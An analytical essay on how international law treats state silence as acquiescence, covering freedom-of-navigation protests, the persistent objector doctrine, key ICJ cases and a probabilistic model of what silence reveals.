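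The *Lassen* operation of 2015 shows how a state can protest without clearly telling the other state what it objects to. The ship passed within 12 nautical miles of Subi Reef, which in its natural state is under water at high tide and so would not normally have a territorial sea. Santicola, a US Navy lawyer writing in a personal capacity, recounts that officials' statements left experts unsure which Chinese claim the ship had challenged. Even a US government commission on China could only describe what the message "appears" to have been. The Secretary of Defense gave a clear account in a letter to a senator dated eight weeks after the passage, but Santicola found no sign that China received anything similar.

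In the latest reporting year the Department of War counted operational challenges to 32 claims by 17 claimants, up from 19 claims by 11 claimants the year before. The 2023 figures were 29 and 17, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases Fiscal Year 2023 Freedom of Navigation Report* (2024). Ten of the 32 claims required foreign warships to get permission or give notice before entering the territorial sea. China and Vietnam accounted for four claims each. Allies or partners joined the challenges to two claims, a Chinese claim to historic rights in the South China Sea and a Yemeni permission rule. The report does not give the number of operations against each claim, so the totals measure the programme's breadth better than its intensity.

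*Taking Maritime Hegemony and “Double Standards” to the Extreme* (Bao, 2026), a critique by a Chinese legal scholar, argues that the United States chooses which states to challenge based on its political relations with them. The United States last challenged the Philippines, an ally, in 2018, and has challenged no claimant in Oceania since 2020, although its own manual lists excessive claims by Australia. O’Hara’s dissertation, *The Navy as a Political Instrument*, partly supports the complaint. Using data on every coastal state from 1979 to 2013, it finds that the United States was inconsistent about when it sent a diplomatic protest or a warship. However, the 2025 list includes Albania and Thailand, both American allies.

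The navy's selective passages do not necessarily mean that the United States protested selectively, since the State Department may have objected in writing where the navy did not sail. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the Department of War refers readers to the State Department's digest of legal practice for the diplomatic record, and Bao notes that the latest volume covers 2023.

Bao's point about wording may be more damaging. From 2017 to 2022, the annual reports described one challenged Chinese position as a claim to territorial seas around features not entitled to them. Since the 2023 report, they have called it a claim to "historic rights", which is much less specific. A new claim must be clearly defined before silence can help change the law, and it seems fair to require the same of an objection meant to stop the change.

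China contests the programme itself. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, published a commentary saying the operations have no basis in the convention or in custom and violate the ban on the threat or use of force. Each side has put a legal objection to the other's conduct on record, so neither can easily treat the other as having accepted its view.

### Whether words are enough

The US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations warns that if maritime nations do not actively exercise their rights, other states may in time regard restrictions on them as accepted and binding. Santicola rejects the idea that the law requires naval operations to preserve these rights. The International Law Association says verbal protests are sufficient, and Santicola finds no judgment in which the International Court of Justice treated a state as having acquiesced because it protested only in words.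 In the *Gulf of Maine* case of 1984, the Court did not hold it against the United States that it had deliberately refrained from granting oil leases in waters it disputed with Canada.

There are also practical arguments against requiring physical action. A poor state without a navy could not protect its rights. Santicola gives the example of Mauritius, which would have had to challenge Britain physically over the Chagos Archipelago. The requirement would also apply to both sides of a dispute. When two American bombers strayed over waters that China claimed in the South China Sea in 2015, China sent a diplomatic protest. On the US Navy's reasoning, China might have had to respond more forcefully to avoid accepting the flight, which the United States would probably not have welcomed. Physical challenges can also lead to fighting. In 1981, during an American challenge to Libya's claim over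 the Gulf of Sidra, Libyan aircraft fired on American fighters, which then shot down two Libyan aircraft.

Some older writers thought protest had less effect. MacGibbon thought that a tribunal would give little weight to an isolated protest if the other state carried on and the protester did nothing more, and that courts would look for some attempt to use the available procedures for settling the dispute. Miyoshi quotes Verykios, who wrote in 1934 that a protest without other action becomes "academic" and "useless" in time. Miyoshi also quotes D. H. N. Johnson, who in 1950 called protest no more than a temporary bar, since a state could by then take its complaint to the United Nations or the International Court of Justice.

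These warnings concern the acquisition of territory more than the making of general rules. A state that occupies land gains from every year it stays there, and a rival that sends a note once a decade may seem to have given up. Miyoshi also finds Johnson too optimistic about courts, because many governments, including those around the East Asian seas, do not accept third-party settlement. The forceful opposition that older writers might have expected is now unlawful. The sensible version of the requirement is that a state should use the peaceful means open to it. Diplomatic correspondence met that standard in *Chamizal*.

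Santicola seems right that, for custom, a state that has clearly objected has not acquiesced. The navy's handbook makes more sense as advice about evidence. If every foreign navy objected in writing to a permission rule but asked for permission anyway, the coastal state could point to years of uniform compliance, and a lawyer would have to weigh the objections against the conduct. Regular passages without permission prevent such a record. They may also lead to agreement. After Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, the two governments negotiated, and in 1989 they issued a joint interpretation of the rules on innocent passage.

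### The persistent objector

A rule can form despite protests. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, a state that objected while the rule was forming and kept objecting is a persistent objector and remains exempt. The state has to prove that it qualifies. It must have objected before the rule came into existence, preferably as early as possible, because a later objection has no effect. Its refusal to accept the rule must be unambiguous, and it must have told other states, so an internal legal memorandum is not enough. It must also maintain the objection without significant contradictions. If it abandons the objection, the rule binds it. The Commission leaves open how persistent objection relates to peremptory norms, the small group of rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

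Lawyers usually cite the *Fisheries* judgment for the persistent objector doctrine, although it is better known for its treatment of British silence. The International Court of Justice found that the ten-mile limit was not a general rule. It added that the limit would in any event not apply to Norway, which had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast. The remark supports the doctrine, but the Court did not need it to decide the case.

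States and lawyers disagree about how much the persistent objector doctrine is used. The International Law Commission says that states invoke it, and courts recognize it, "not infrequently", and cites decisions by human rights bodies, a World Trade Organization panel and national courts. Santicola reports little evidence that states rely on it to escape a rule. Both may be correct, because a court can acknowledge the doctrine in passing without exempting any state. According to a United Nations record of the Commission's 2018 debate, one member, Pavel Šturma, observed that the International Court of Justice had decided few cases on the doctrine. He also feared that applying it to peremptory norms would make such norms virtually impossible. South Korea told the Commission that the doctrine was among the most controversial in the theory of custom, while Singapore and the Nordic countries supported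 it.

The territorial sea is a discouraging precedent for states that want to object to an emerging customary rule, because those that had resisted the 12-mile limit eventually dropped their objections as part of the wider bargain over the law of the sea. The International Law Commission replies that the difficulty of keeping up an objection does not disprove the persistent objector rule. That is logically correct, but there is still little evidence that states can hold out in practice.

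Governments argued most about the duty to keep objecting. The Netherlands said that a state which has clearly refused to be bound while a rule is forming should not have to repeat its objection, and should lose its exemption only if it later supports the rule. It first raised this point against the Commission's text in 2015. Israel wanted any withdrawal of an objection to be express, because a state may fall silent for reasons unrelated to law. The United States criticized an example in the draft which implied that an objector might have to speak up at any conference that reaffirmed the rule. It said a delegation might stay quiet there for political or practical reasons. The final text does not include the example.

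The Commission kept the requirement but softened it in the commentary. States need not react every time, especially if others already know their position, but they must repeat the objection when others could reasonably take their silence to mean they had dropped it.

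## When silence counts as acceptance

Most states never object to a practice, so lawyers need a way to decide whether their silence amounts to acceptance. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 10(3), states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

The International Court of Justice now considers a state's silence in most of its decisions. Azaria (2024), in *State Silence as Acceptance* (*British Yearbook of International Law*), reports that it did so in 20% of its decisions from 1947 to 1949, 26% in the 1950s, 89% in 2000–2009 and 84% in 2010–2019. The Court decided very few cases in the 1940s, so the earliest figure means little by itself. Judges who consider a state's silence may also well give it no weight.

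### The wording of the test

A state fails to react when it responds neither in words nor by conduct. Whether a state reacted is a question of fact, and Azaria warns against presuming the answer. A researcher who cannot obtain a government's statements may wrongly conclude that it made none.

The Commission refers to a failure to react to "a practice". Azaria is more specific and requires a legal claim that is assertive, determinate and consistently held, and that affects the silent state's rights. A state can make such a claim through its conduct, as long as others can tell what it is claiming. In a case that the Court decided in 2021, Kenya argued that Somalia had acquiesced in a sea boundary along a parallel of latitude, but Kenya's own legislation and its filing with the continental shelf commission contradicted that claim. The Court found no compelling evidence that Kenya had maintained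 the claim consistently, or therefore that the claim had called for a response from Somalia.

The Commission says that circumstances call for a reaction when, for example, a practice affects the silent state's interests or rights, usually for the worse. It adds that a failure to protest may be particularly significant where another state has taken concrete action that the silent state knows about and that immediately harms its interests. Azaria complains that neither the Commission nor the courts have explained more generally which circumstances count. Her 2026 formulation mentions only rights, so it would leave out some states that the Commission's wording includes. For example, a country whose canneries depend on foreign trawlers has an interest in where those trawlers may fish, but probably no right of its own at stake.

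A state is in a position to react only if it knows of the practice and has enough time and ability to respond. Its knowledge may be actual, or it may be constructive, which means presumed because the practice was public enough. The acting state does not have to notify anyone. Azaria thinks that a clear legal claim in a social media post or a television interview could in principle be public enough, though no court has decided the point.

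Courts have taken account of a state's inability to respond when its government had broken down. In the Somali case, the Court said it had to consider the civil war that deprived Somalia of a fully operational government between 1991 and 2005. In a 1998 award on a dispute between Eritrea and Yemen over islands in the Red Sea, the arbitrators thought it might be unreasonable to hold Ethiopia's earlier silence against Eritrea. Ethiopia governed Eritrea at the time, and its regime was close to collapse when it failed to find and protest the terms of an agreement. But the arbitrators noted that Eritrea, by then independent and at peace, did not protest in 1993 when an oil company licensed by Yemen built an airstrip on one of the islands.

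The silence must also last for a reasonable time. No court has fixed a general period, and what is reasonable depends on how often the acting state repeats its conduct, how important the interests are and whether the silent state actually knew of the conduct. The period starts only once the silent state is in a position to react.

Even silence that meets all these conditions only "may serve as evidence" of acceptance. The Commission says that tolerance of a practice is evidence when it represents concurrence in that practice, and that the conditions are meant to exclude inaction for reasons unrelated to legality. It also allows a state to give another explanation for its inaction.

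### Weighing the conditions together

Azaria calls the interpretation of silence a "single combined operation", in which strongly meeting one condition lowers the threshold for the others. If a claim is determinate, consistent and widespread, more of the affected states should respond, they are more likely to have known of it, and a shorter silence may be enough. A vague or changing claim has the opposite effects. Each condition presumably has a minimum, though, because Azaria requires all of them to be present.

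In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, Norway had strong evidence for every condition. It had published its 1869 decree, and the Court found that the decree clearly described the line as the application of a system. The Court also found that Norway had applied the system consistently. Britain had a working government and decades in which to object.

Britain's knowledge of the decree was the least certain element. The Court reasoned that a North Sea coastal state with a great interest in those fisheries, and a traditional concern for the freedom of the seas, "could not have been ignorant" of the decree, and it did not require proof that any British official had read it. The same facts therefore helped to show both that Britain had reason to object and that it must have known of the decree. This is fair in Britain's case, since a country with a large fishing fleet can be expected to follow its neighbours'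 fisheries laws. It would be less fair to presume that every state with an interest at stake monitors foreign decrees.

The dispute reached the Court because Norway issued another decree in 1935 reserving fishing grounds north of the Arctic Circle for its own nationals. The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 18 December 1951* upheld the method of drawing the lines (ten votes to two) and the lines themselves (eight to four). Norway's evidence was so strong throughout that the case does not show how little evidence would have been enough. If Norway had published nothing and had only occasionally turned trawlers away without explanation, Britain would have had a good argument that even sixty years of silence did not count as acceptance.

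### Maps, permits and decrees

Later cases come closer to the limits of when silence counts as acceptance. In 1904 France, which ruled Cambodia as a protectorate, agreed with Siam (now Thailand) that their frontier would follow the watershed. Siam lacked the technical means to map it, so the Siamese members of the boundary commission asked their French colleagues to have the maps made. One map departed from the watershed and put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. France sent it to Siamese officials, who did not object. In the *Temple of Preah Vihear* case of 1962, the Court held that Siam had acquiesced in the line on the map.

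Siam clearly knew of the map, but a government without surveyors might not notice that a line on a map is in the wrong place. The Court did not expressly consider Siam's technical capacity when assessing its silence. Azaria infers that a state can lack such capacity and still be in a position to react, but suggests that courts could consider this weakness when deciding what the state should have known. This would have helped Siam, which was able to protest but had difficulty recognizing the error.

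Azaria also reads the judgment as implying that two years of silence can be enough in a dispute over a territorial boundary. But in the *Gulf of Maine* case of 1984, the United States had been silent for almost five years after Canada issued its first exploration permits on Georges Bank, and the judges thought this too short. The nature of the two claims may explain the difference. The French map showed exactly where one country ended and the other began, and France had delivered it to the government concerned. The United States would have had to work out from a set of permits what boundary Canada was claiming. The two-year figure needs some caution because the Court also relied on a later occasion when Siam did not react to what the judges called "an obvious rival claim".

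*Pedra Branca*, decided in 2008, concerned a small island that both Malaysia and Singapore claimed. The Court accepted that sovereignty over territory may pass if the state that holds it fails to respond when another state acts as sovereign there. "Silence may also speak", the judges wrote, but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. Singapore had acted as sovereign for almost thirty years without a Malaysian protest, and the Court found that Malaysia had acquiesced in the transfer. Malaysia therefore lost the island without signing an agreement to cede it.

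In *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), the International Court of Justice had to interpret several silences in a dispute partly over three tiny uninhabited islands. According to the judgment, Equatorial Guinea issued a decree in 1970, two years after its independence from Spain, that described the islands as an integral part of its territory. It sent the decree to the UN Secretary-General, and the United Nations circulated it to all member states, including Gabon. The Court had no evidence that Gabon objected. A decree circulated this way is much harder to overlook than one published in a foreign official gazette, so the case for presuming knowledge was stronger than in *Fisheries*.

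The Court held, by thirteen votes to two, that Equatorial Guinea had succeeded to Spain's title rather than gaining title through the decree. Spain already had title at independence in 1968 through a continuous and uncontested display of authority. France's silence therefore mattered more than Gabon's, since France had not protested while Spain exercised authority over the islands after 1900. The judges also had express evidence, as France had recognized the largest island as a dependency of Spanish Corisco in the 1880s, and Gabon had signed a protocol in 1962 accepting Spain's authority over a beacon on another of the islands. International Law Blog's *The Notion of Title* (2025) likewise describes state conduct in the case as evidence of title. Judge Yusuf agreed with the result but objected to relying on a colonial power's display of authority in occupied African territory.

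Gabon's silence about its own legal argument damaged its case in its dispute with Equatorial Guinea. Gabon relied on a boundary convention that it said the two presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. From 1979 to 2003 the two governments negotiated over matters that this text had supposedly settled, and neither mentioned it. Gabon did not cite it even in 1999, when it protested against a decree in which Equatorial Guinea used the disputed islands to draw a sea boundary. Gabon argued before the International Court of Justice (2025) that a treaty does not cease to exist because everyone has forgotten it. The Court instead considered whether the two states had ever meant the text to bind them, and found compelling indications in their conduct that they had not. It said that clear and consistent conduct by both parties over a sustained period may carry more weight than the conduct of one. A government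 that protests without stating its legal basis may therefore preserve its claim but weaken the legal argument for it.

Equatorial Guinea argued that Spain and France had, through their conduct, approved a 1901 proposal for the mainland boundary. Spain had run schools, courts and censuses in towns beyond the line that the two powers had agreed in 1900. But France had protested against Spanish incursions, and the Court found no approval.

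### From boundaries to general rules

Most of these disputes involve two states and a particular piece of land or sea. Azaria told governments' legal advisers that courts have mainly interpreted silence in such cases, with facts dating from the nineteenth or early twentieth century. It is doubtful whether silence that meets the conditions judges developed in those cases can show that states have accepted a rule that applies to all states.

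A boundary claim mainly concerns the neighbouring state, so if Siam did not object to the French map, nobody else was likely to do so on its behalf. But a claim that any state may fly over another to measure radiation concerns every government a little and most of them not urgently, so each can reasonably leave the objection to a state with more at stake. Unlike Siam's silence about the map, which harmed only Siam, a government's silence about a general rule becomes evidence in arguments over what binds other states as well.

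The Commission partly acknowledged this problem. A footnote in its commentary (United Nations, 2019) quotes the *Pedra Branca* remark about silence but notes that the Court made it "in a different context". Another footnote says that a practice may be seen as affecting all or virtually all states. Few governments could keep up if they all had to react to every such practice. *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs) illustrates the difficulty with espionage. A state that knows it has been spied on would be expected to protest, but it is much less clear that a state must protest when it merely observes spying on others.

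Some of the Commission's authorities do concern general rules. In the *Lotus* case, the judges pointed out that Italian and Belgian courts had previously heard criminal cases over collisions with foreign ships, and that neither France nor Germany, whose ships were involved, had protested. They thought it "hardly probable" that these governments would have stayed silent if they had really considered the trials unlawful. This is a good use of silence, because France and Germany were directly affected and had a specific prosecution to object to. It was also modest, since the judges used the silence only to cast doubt on an alleged prohibition.

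*Fisheries* is more ambiguous. The Court used general toleration by foreign states to support the legality of Norway's method. But it also said that this toleration, together with Britain's own interest and long abstention, would in any case have entitled Norway to enforce its system against Britain. A lawyer can therefore cite the judgment either for a general rule or for a result between two countries, and the latter needs much less evidence.

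Under the Commission's 2018 conclusions on how states' later practice affects the interpretation of treaties, silence can also amount to acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Britain wanted the text to say "manifestly call" because it feared that states would change a treaty's meaning inadvertently, and the Czech Republic opposed including silence at all. The Commission applied the idea to the expert committees that monitor treaties. It said that states cannot usually be expected to take a position on every committee pronouncement addressed to another state or to all states, but that they may have to respond to one addressed specifically to them.

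These conditions seem a sensible guide for general rules of custom too, but a claim made to the world at large should create a weaker expectation of a reply than one made to a particular state. A single state's silence may settle a boundary, but to support a general rule, a lawyer would need the silence of many states, including those with an evident reason to object, and would still have to find a general practice.

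### Lauterpacht and MacGibbon on the duty to protest

Hersch Lauterpacht, a British scholar who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice, wrote of a "duty to protest" in a 1950 article on the new claims to the continental shelf. When states publicly proclaimed a new practice and nobody objected, he took the silence as evidence that the practice conformed to international law. He did not extend this reasoning to every claim. He thought that existing law had not prohibited the shelf claims, and he stressed that they were frequent and uniform.

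Lauterpacht's main reason for treating silence as acceptance was stability. States often cannot take each other to court, so if a government could ignore a claim for years and contest it when convenient, other states would be left uncertain about the law. He said states could not be allowed to play "fast and loose". He also thought the passage of a reasonable time mattered less in forming custom than elsewhere. Azaria objects that Lauterpacht did not consider how much the silent state had to know, or that small and weak states would inevitably stay silent in most such cases.

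MacGibbon, who had written on protest in 1953, took a more restrictive view of acquiescence in articles published in 1954 and 1957. He argued that silence counts only where a state had to react to preserve its rights, and only if it knew or should have known of the acts. When in doubt, a lawyer should be slow to find acquiescence.

MacGibbon also distinguished between customary rights and customary duties. If a state claims a right that others need only tolerate, their continued silence may be enough to establish it. If the claim requires others to act, silence is not enough, and he thought a conviction of legal obligation might then become essential. For example, a right to fly over a neighbouring state's damaged reactor requires that state only to tolerate the flight. A duty to hand over data from the reactor requires action, and a government that neither objects to the supposed duty nor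 hands over data has shown little sign of accepting it.

The disagreement over a "duty" to protest is smaller than the word suggests, because nobody thinks that a government breaks the law by failing to protest. Azaria describes an expectation that a state may disregard, though it then suffers a legal disadvantage. The practical difference is that Lauterpacht would have a state explain its silence about a well-publicized claim, while MacGibbon would first have the state relying on that silence show that the claim called for a response.

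The Commission's conditions are much closer to MacGibbon's approach, and Wood likewise treated acceptance by silence as exceptional in his reports. But Conclusion 10(3) applies the same test to rights and duties. This probably matters less than it seems to, because a lawyer must establish practice separately and should then notice that the silent states are not performing the supposed duty.

### Real consent or a presumption

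Even if all the conditions are met, the silent government may have disagreed. One justification for still holding it to the claim is that it chose silence to express consent. The Court's remark in *Pedra Branca* that silence may "speak" suggests this view. Azaria, in *Not All State Silences 'Speak'*, rejects the assumption behind this view and treats acquiescence as a legal presumption based on the circumstances.

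The Court has used language that supports both accounts. In *Gulf of Maine*, the judges defined acquiescence as "equivalent to tacit recognition", shown by conduct that the other party may interpret as consent. Under this definition, the other side's reasonable understanding is decisive, whatever the silent government intended. The Court repeated the definition in the Somali case in 2021. In a 1992 case between El Salvador and Honduras, the judges referred to a "presumption of acquiescence", which a late Honduran protest could not displace. The theorist Martti Koskenniemi uses acquiescence as a prime example of how international lawyers alternate between explaining obligations by what states have agreed to and by standards that bind them regardless.

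A presumption helps a judge who must decide a case without knowing what a government thought. It lets the judge infer an uncertain fact, acceptance, from an established one, silence. A judge who applies the presumption thinks the state probably did accept the claim, whereas a legal fiction would treat the state as having accepted it even though everyone knew it had not. Estoppel is different from both. As the British scholar Hugh Thirlway explained, a party that pleads estoppel concedes that the other state did not accept the claim, but argues that the other state misled others too badly to be allowed to say so.

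Azaria gives two justifications for presuming that silence means acceptance. The first is probability. Governments routinely protest to protect their rights, so one that says nothing about a clear and persistent claim against its interests has probably accepted it. The judges in *Lotus* reasoned this way about France and Germany. But some governments will stay silent for diplomatic or economic reasons even when every condition is met, so Azaria adds a second justification, based on values. The law tolerates some mistaken findings of acceptance so that legal relations are predictable and the law can develop. She compares this with Jeremy Bentham's defence of the presumption of innocence, which accepts some acquittals of guilty people because convicting the innocent is worse.

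The presumption explains the cases better than real consent does. The Court did not need to find out whether Siamese officials had privately agreed with the French map. In the Gabon case, the judges did look at internal French documents about the 1901 boundary proposal. In one of them, from 1927, a colonial governor-general complained of Spanish acts on territory that was "unquestionably" French. But France had also protested openly, so the documents only confirmed what Spain could already have known. The Court did not decide whether private disagreement would have helped France if it had said nothing in public. Michael Akehurst, another British scholar, thought it should not, because what counts is what a state says or does not say in public.

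Azaria's appeal to predictability is strongest for old boundaries. If two countries have lived with a boundary for fifty years, finding that they accepted it preserves the existing arrangement. When a state claims a new general right, however, other states have been relying on the existing rule, and presuming that they accept the claim may disturb that reliance. Requiring the claim to be determinate and consistent reduces this risk, but the argument then depends more on the value of legal development, and it is not obvious that law should develop through silence.

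The argument that silence probably means acceptance depends on how governments behave. Silence can also point to opposition, and courts have sometimes inferred from it that two states were in dispute. A silent state may try to rebut a finding of acceptance by explaining why it stayed silent, but Azaria finds that international courts have rarely accepted such explanations. This practice is defensible only if governments usually object when they disagree with a claim and know that an answer is expected.

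## Why states stay silent and how far that weakens the inference

Governments that disagree with a legal claim often have good reasons to say nothing about it. Silence is fair evidence of acceptance if such governments seldom stay silent, but very weak evidence if they usually do, even where the legal conditions for acquiescence are met.

### Reasons other than agreement

Sometimes a government stays silent because it does not know about the claim. In *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) catalogued more than 400 letters in which states told the UN Security Council that they had used force in self-defence, and noted that other UN members apparently do not routinely hear of such letters. They also observed that states cannot comment on every act or statement that touches international law, so silence is the normal response.

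Other governments know of the claim but are not ready to answer it. A foreign ministry with a handful of lawyers has to choose which claims to answer, and several departments usually have to agree before the state has a position. Officials may also be waiting for facts, such as whether a drone that crossed the border had lost its way. Some governments accept the other state's view of the law and doubt only its account of events.

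A government may also stay silent because it trusts the other side too much to check its work. Siam did not object to the French map that put the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wellington Koo* (Koo, 1962) quotes the head of the Siamese boundary commissioners as saying that his government had "complete confidence in the French officers" who were to draw the map. Koo found no record that the joint commission had discussed the line at the temple. Its members had planned a final meeting for March 1907, but negotiations over a new treaty superseded it.

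The legal test accounts for some reasons for silence, because it requires that the state knew of the claim and had the time and ability to respond. It accounts much less well for a government that understands the claim but decides that objecting would be too damaging. A state that depends on the acting state for its defence may object only in private, and outsiders would then count it as silent.

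Fear can also keep a state silent. In 1930 Prince Damrong, who headed Siam's Supreme State Council, visited Preah Vihear as a private person, and the French received him as a guest of state. Angkor Database's *Prince Damrong in Preah Vihear, 1930* includes his daughter's explanation that he did not dare to protest at this display of French authority because it was generally known that "we only give the French an excuse to seize more territory by protesting". In *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962), the ICJ nevertheless took Siam's failure to react to the visit as tacit recognition that the temple belonged to Cambodia, then a French protectorate.

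A state that learned of a flight from an intercepted message might expose its source by complaining. Another might prefer not to correspond with a claimant government it does not recognise. A government may also stay silent because it wants to do the same thing itself one day. This motive is probably strongest in states that already have the necessary technology or expect to have it soon, as the leading AI states do.

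### What government lawyers reported

The best direct evidence about these motives comes from State Silence, a University College London research project that Azaria directs. The project sent an anonymous questionnaire to government legal advisers. According to *The Silence of States in International Law*, a report on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, the researchers circulated it in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The questionnaire's main question was when a state is expected to react to a use of force against another state.

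In March 2026 Azaria briefed European governments' legal advisers on the replies. The researchers had listed in advance eleven non-legal reasons for silence, and the respondents had between them experienced all eleven, to varying degrees. Nobody had answered from the Asian and Pacific group, which contains more than a quarter of the UN's members, including China, India and Japan.

These replies show that the reasons exist outside academic articles, but not how common any of them is. In the speech, Azaria did not list the eleven reasons or say how many advisers had replied. A prepared list also makes it easier to tick a listed reason than to report one the researchers had not thought of. The respondents chose to take part, and government lawyers have a professional interest in the view that silence does not commit their clients to anything. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but it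 prevents anyone from comparing their answers with what their governments did. Because the question was about reasons other than legal agreement, the answers cannot show how often silence was agreement.

Perhaps more important, the advisers disagreed about whether a state is expected to react to a use of force against another state, and some said they did not know. The inference that silence probably means acceptance depends on governments knowing when a response is due. If their own lawyers are unsure, many objecting governments will stay silent without thinking that they have conceded anything.

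### Strategic silence

Strategic silence is a deliberate choice not to state a legal position, in order to keep options open or avoid adverse consequences. Silence is not strategic if the government has never heard of the claim or has not yet addressed it, though outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

Suppose a state claims a right to fly drones over any damaged nuclear power station, and a neighbour owns similar drones and some ageing reactors. Protesting would make the neighbour's own flights harder to defend later, while endorsing the claim would invite flights over its reactors. By saying nothing, it can avoid a quarrel and wait to see whether the claim succeeds.

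Azaria told the advisers that waiting has risks. If nobody objects to repeated and widespread breaches, a rule may eventually lapse through disuse, although she saw no evidence that the ban on force was close to lapsing. Silence also leaves what she called a "normative space", in which other states can press new claims. Once these claims are clear, consistent and well known, the silent state may be expected to reply, and it has to choose its position after others have shaped the argument. It may also have lost its chance of an exemption, because a persistent objector has to object before the rule exists.

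A silent state cannot be sure that a court will read its silence as acceptance rather than opposition. Myanmar's failure to answer a Gambian diplomatic note within a month helped bring it before the International Court of Justice. In 2022 the Court treated that silence as part of the evidence that the two states had been in dispute over alleged genocide.

Lewis and colleagues advise states concerned about the law on the use of force to consider more systematically when to speak and when to stay silent. A government can also take a middle course by announcing that it takes no position and that nobody should treat its silence as acceptance. This accuses no one of a breach, so it should strain relations less than a protest would. A court might give the statement little weight, though, if the government had used the same formula for every incident for thirty years.

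### A worked example

How strongly silence suggests acceptance depends on how objectors behave. In an invented example, 200 governments face the same claim, which half privately accept and half privately object to. Before anyone reacts, the chance that a given government accepts the claim is therefore 50%. Of the 100 that accept it, 90 say nothing and 10 endorse it publicly.

If 70 of the 100 objectors also say nothing, 90 of the 160 silent governments accept the claim. The chance that a silent government accepts it is then 56%, barely higher than before. If only 10 objectors say nothing, 90 of the 100 silent governments accept the claim, and the chance is 90%.

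This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds of acceptance after silence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the silence rate among accepting states to the rate among objecting states. That ratio is about 1.3 in the first case and 9 in the second. It can also fall below 1, so that silence makes acceptance less likely. If half of the accepting governments would have endorsed the claim publicly, while 70% of objectors stayed silent, silence would lower the chance of acceptance from 50% to 42%.

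The example so far assumes that every government has a view. The table adds 100 silent governments that have no view because they have not heard of the claim or have not studied it.

| Invented case | Silent and accepting | Silent and objecting | Silent with no view | Chance that a silent state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of objectors silent | 90 | 70 | 0 | 56% |
| 10% of objectors silent | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90% |
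| 70% of objectors silent, 100 states with no view | 90 | 70 | 100 | 35% |
| 10% of objectors silent, 100 states with no view | 90 | 10 | 100 | 45% |

Even if governments that object nearly always say so, most silent governments may not have accepted anything. The requirement of knowledge therefore matters, because a lawyer who presumes knowledge too readily will count these governments' silence as acceptance.

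The inference also depends on how likely a state was to agree in the first place, and a state is less likely to agree with a claim that harms it. If only 20% of governments accept such a claim, the chance that a silent government accepts it is 24% when 70% of objectors stay silent, and 69% when 10% do. Courts sensibly treat harm as a reason to expect a protest, but because harm also makes agreement less likely, it strengthens the inference only if it makes objectors much more willing to speak.

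Nobody knows how often governments stay silent about claims they object to, but their record of protests offers clues. A government that regularly protests against similar claims rarely stays silent when it objects, so its silence on one occasion is stronger evidence of acceptance. If it protests when a rival makes a claim but says nothing when an ally makes the same one, the alliance is a more likely explanation for its silence than acceptance.

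### Why more silence may add little

Lawyers often rely on the number of silences, either by one state over many years or by many states at once. Counting silences works only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose 90% of accepting states and 70% of objecting states stay silent after an incident, and a government says nothing about ten incidents in a row. If each silence were independent evidence, the ratio of 1.3 between those percentages would apply ten times, and the chance of acceptance would rise from 50% to about 93%.

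But suppose that the 70 silent objectors all depend on the acting state for their defence and never criticise it, while the other 30 protest at the first incident. After ten incidents, the same 70 objectors and 90 accepting states are still silent, so the chance that a silent state accepts the practice is still 56%. The nine later incidents add no evidence, because the same dependence kept the 70 objectors silent each time.

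Real cases will usually fall between these extremes. In the temple case, the Court treated Siam's later conduct as confirming that it had accepted the French map. If Siamese officials had kept quiet about the map because they feared France, the prince's silence in 1930 came from the same fear and confirmed very little. If they had failed to notice the error, his silence had a different cause and should be considered separately, though silence out of fear would still be weak evidence of agreement.

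Silence from a group of states is weaker evidence of acceptance when they did not decide independently. If twenty allies agree to leave the reply to their largest member, their silence reflects one decision, and counting it as twenty acceptances overstates the evidence. Silence from states with different alliances, trading partners and military capabilities is better evidence, especially if some of them are rivals of the acting state, with no friendly relations to protect. But even a rival may stay silent because it wants to remain free to act the same way.

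### What formal models assume

Economists and lawyers have built mathematical models of custom, which can make the assumptions behind an argument about silence explicit. *Stability and Change in International Customary Law* (Fon and Parisi, 2009) models states that object to a rule while it is forming or depart from it afterwards.

In Fon and Parisi's model, a state expects to benefit from a rule with probability α and to have to perform it with probability β. When a state performs with effort *e*, it loses *ae*² and the other state gains *be*. With a discount rate of *r*, the rule is worth (α*be* − β*ae*²)/*r* to the state, which is greatest when *e* = α*b*/(2β*a*). They illustrate this with a duty to rescue foreign ships near one's coast. A country with more ships and a shorter coastline wants a more demanding duty.

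In the model, when a state abandons an established rule and offers less effort, another state acquiesces only down to the level it would itself prefer. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule requires an effort of 10 and the departing state offers 4. If the other state now prefers 7, the rule between the two settles at 7. If it prefers 3, it accepts the 4 on offer. If it prefers 10 or more, it objects and the old rule stands. The model also predicts that a state about to benefit from performance will resist more strongly than a bystander.

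In this model, therefore, a state that acquiesces always benefits from the change. This result follows from the assumptions, because objecting does a state no harm and any state that would lose from the change objects. In the worked example's terms, the rate of silence among objectors is zero, so silence is conclusive proof of acceptance. Fon and Parisi concede in a footnote that a fuller account would have to allow for coercion and relative power.

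The result changes considerably if a government also loses something by objecting. It would then protest only if it expected to lose more from the claim than from the protest. Suppose it loses 5 units by protesting and 1 unit from each incident. If it considers incidents separately, it will let twenty of them pass and lose 20. It may also stay silent in the hope that another state will object. Fon and Parisi's model leaves little room for this, because each state's acquiescence changes only its own relations with the departing state.

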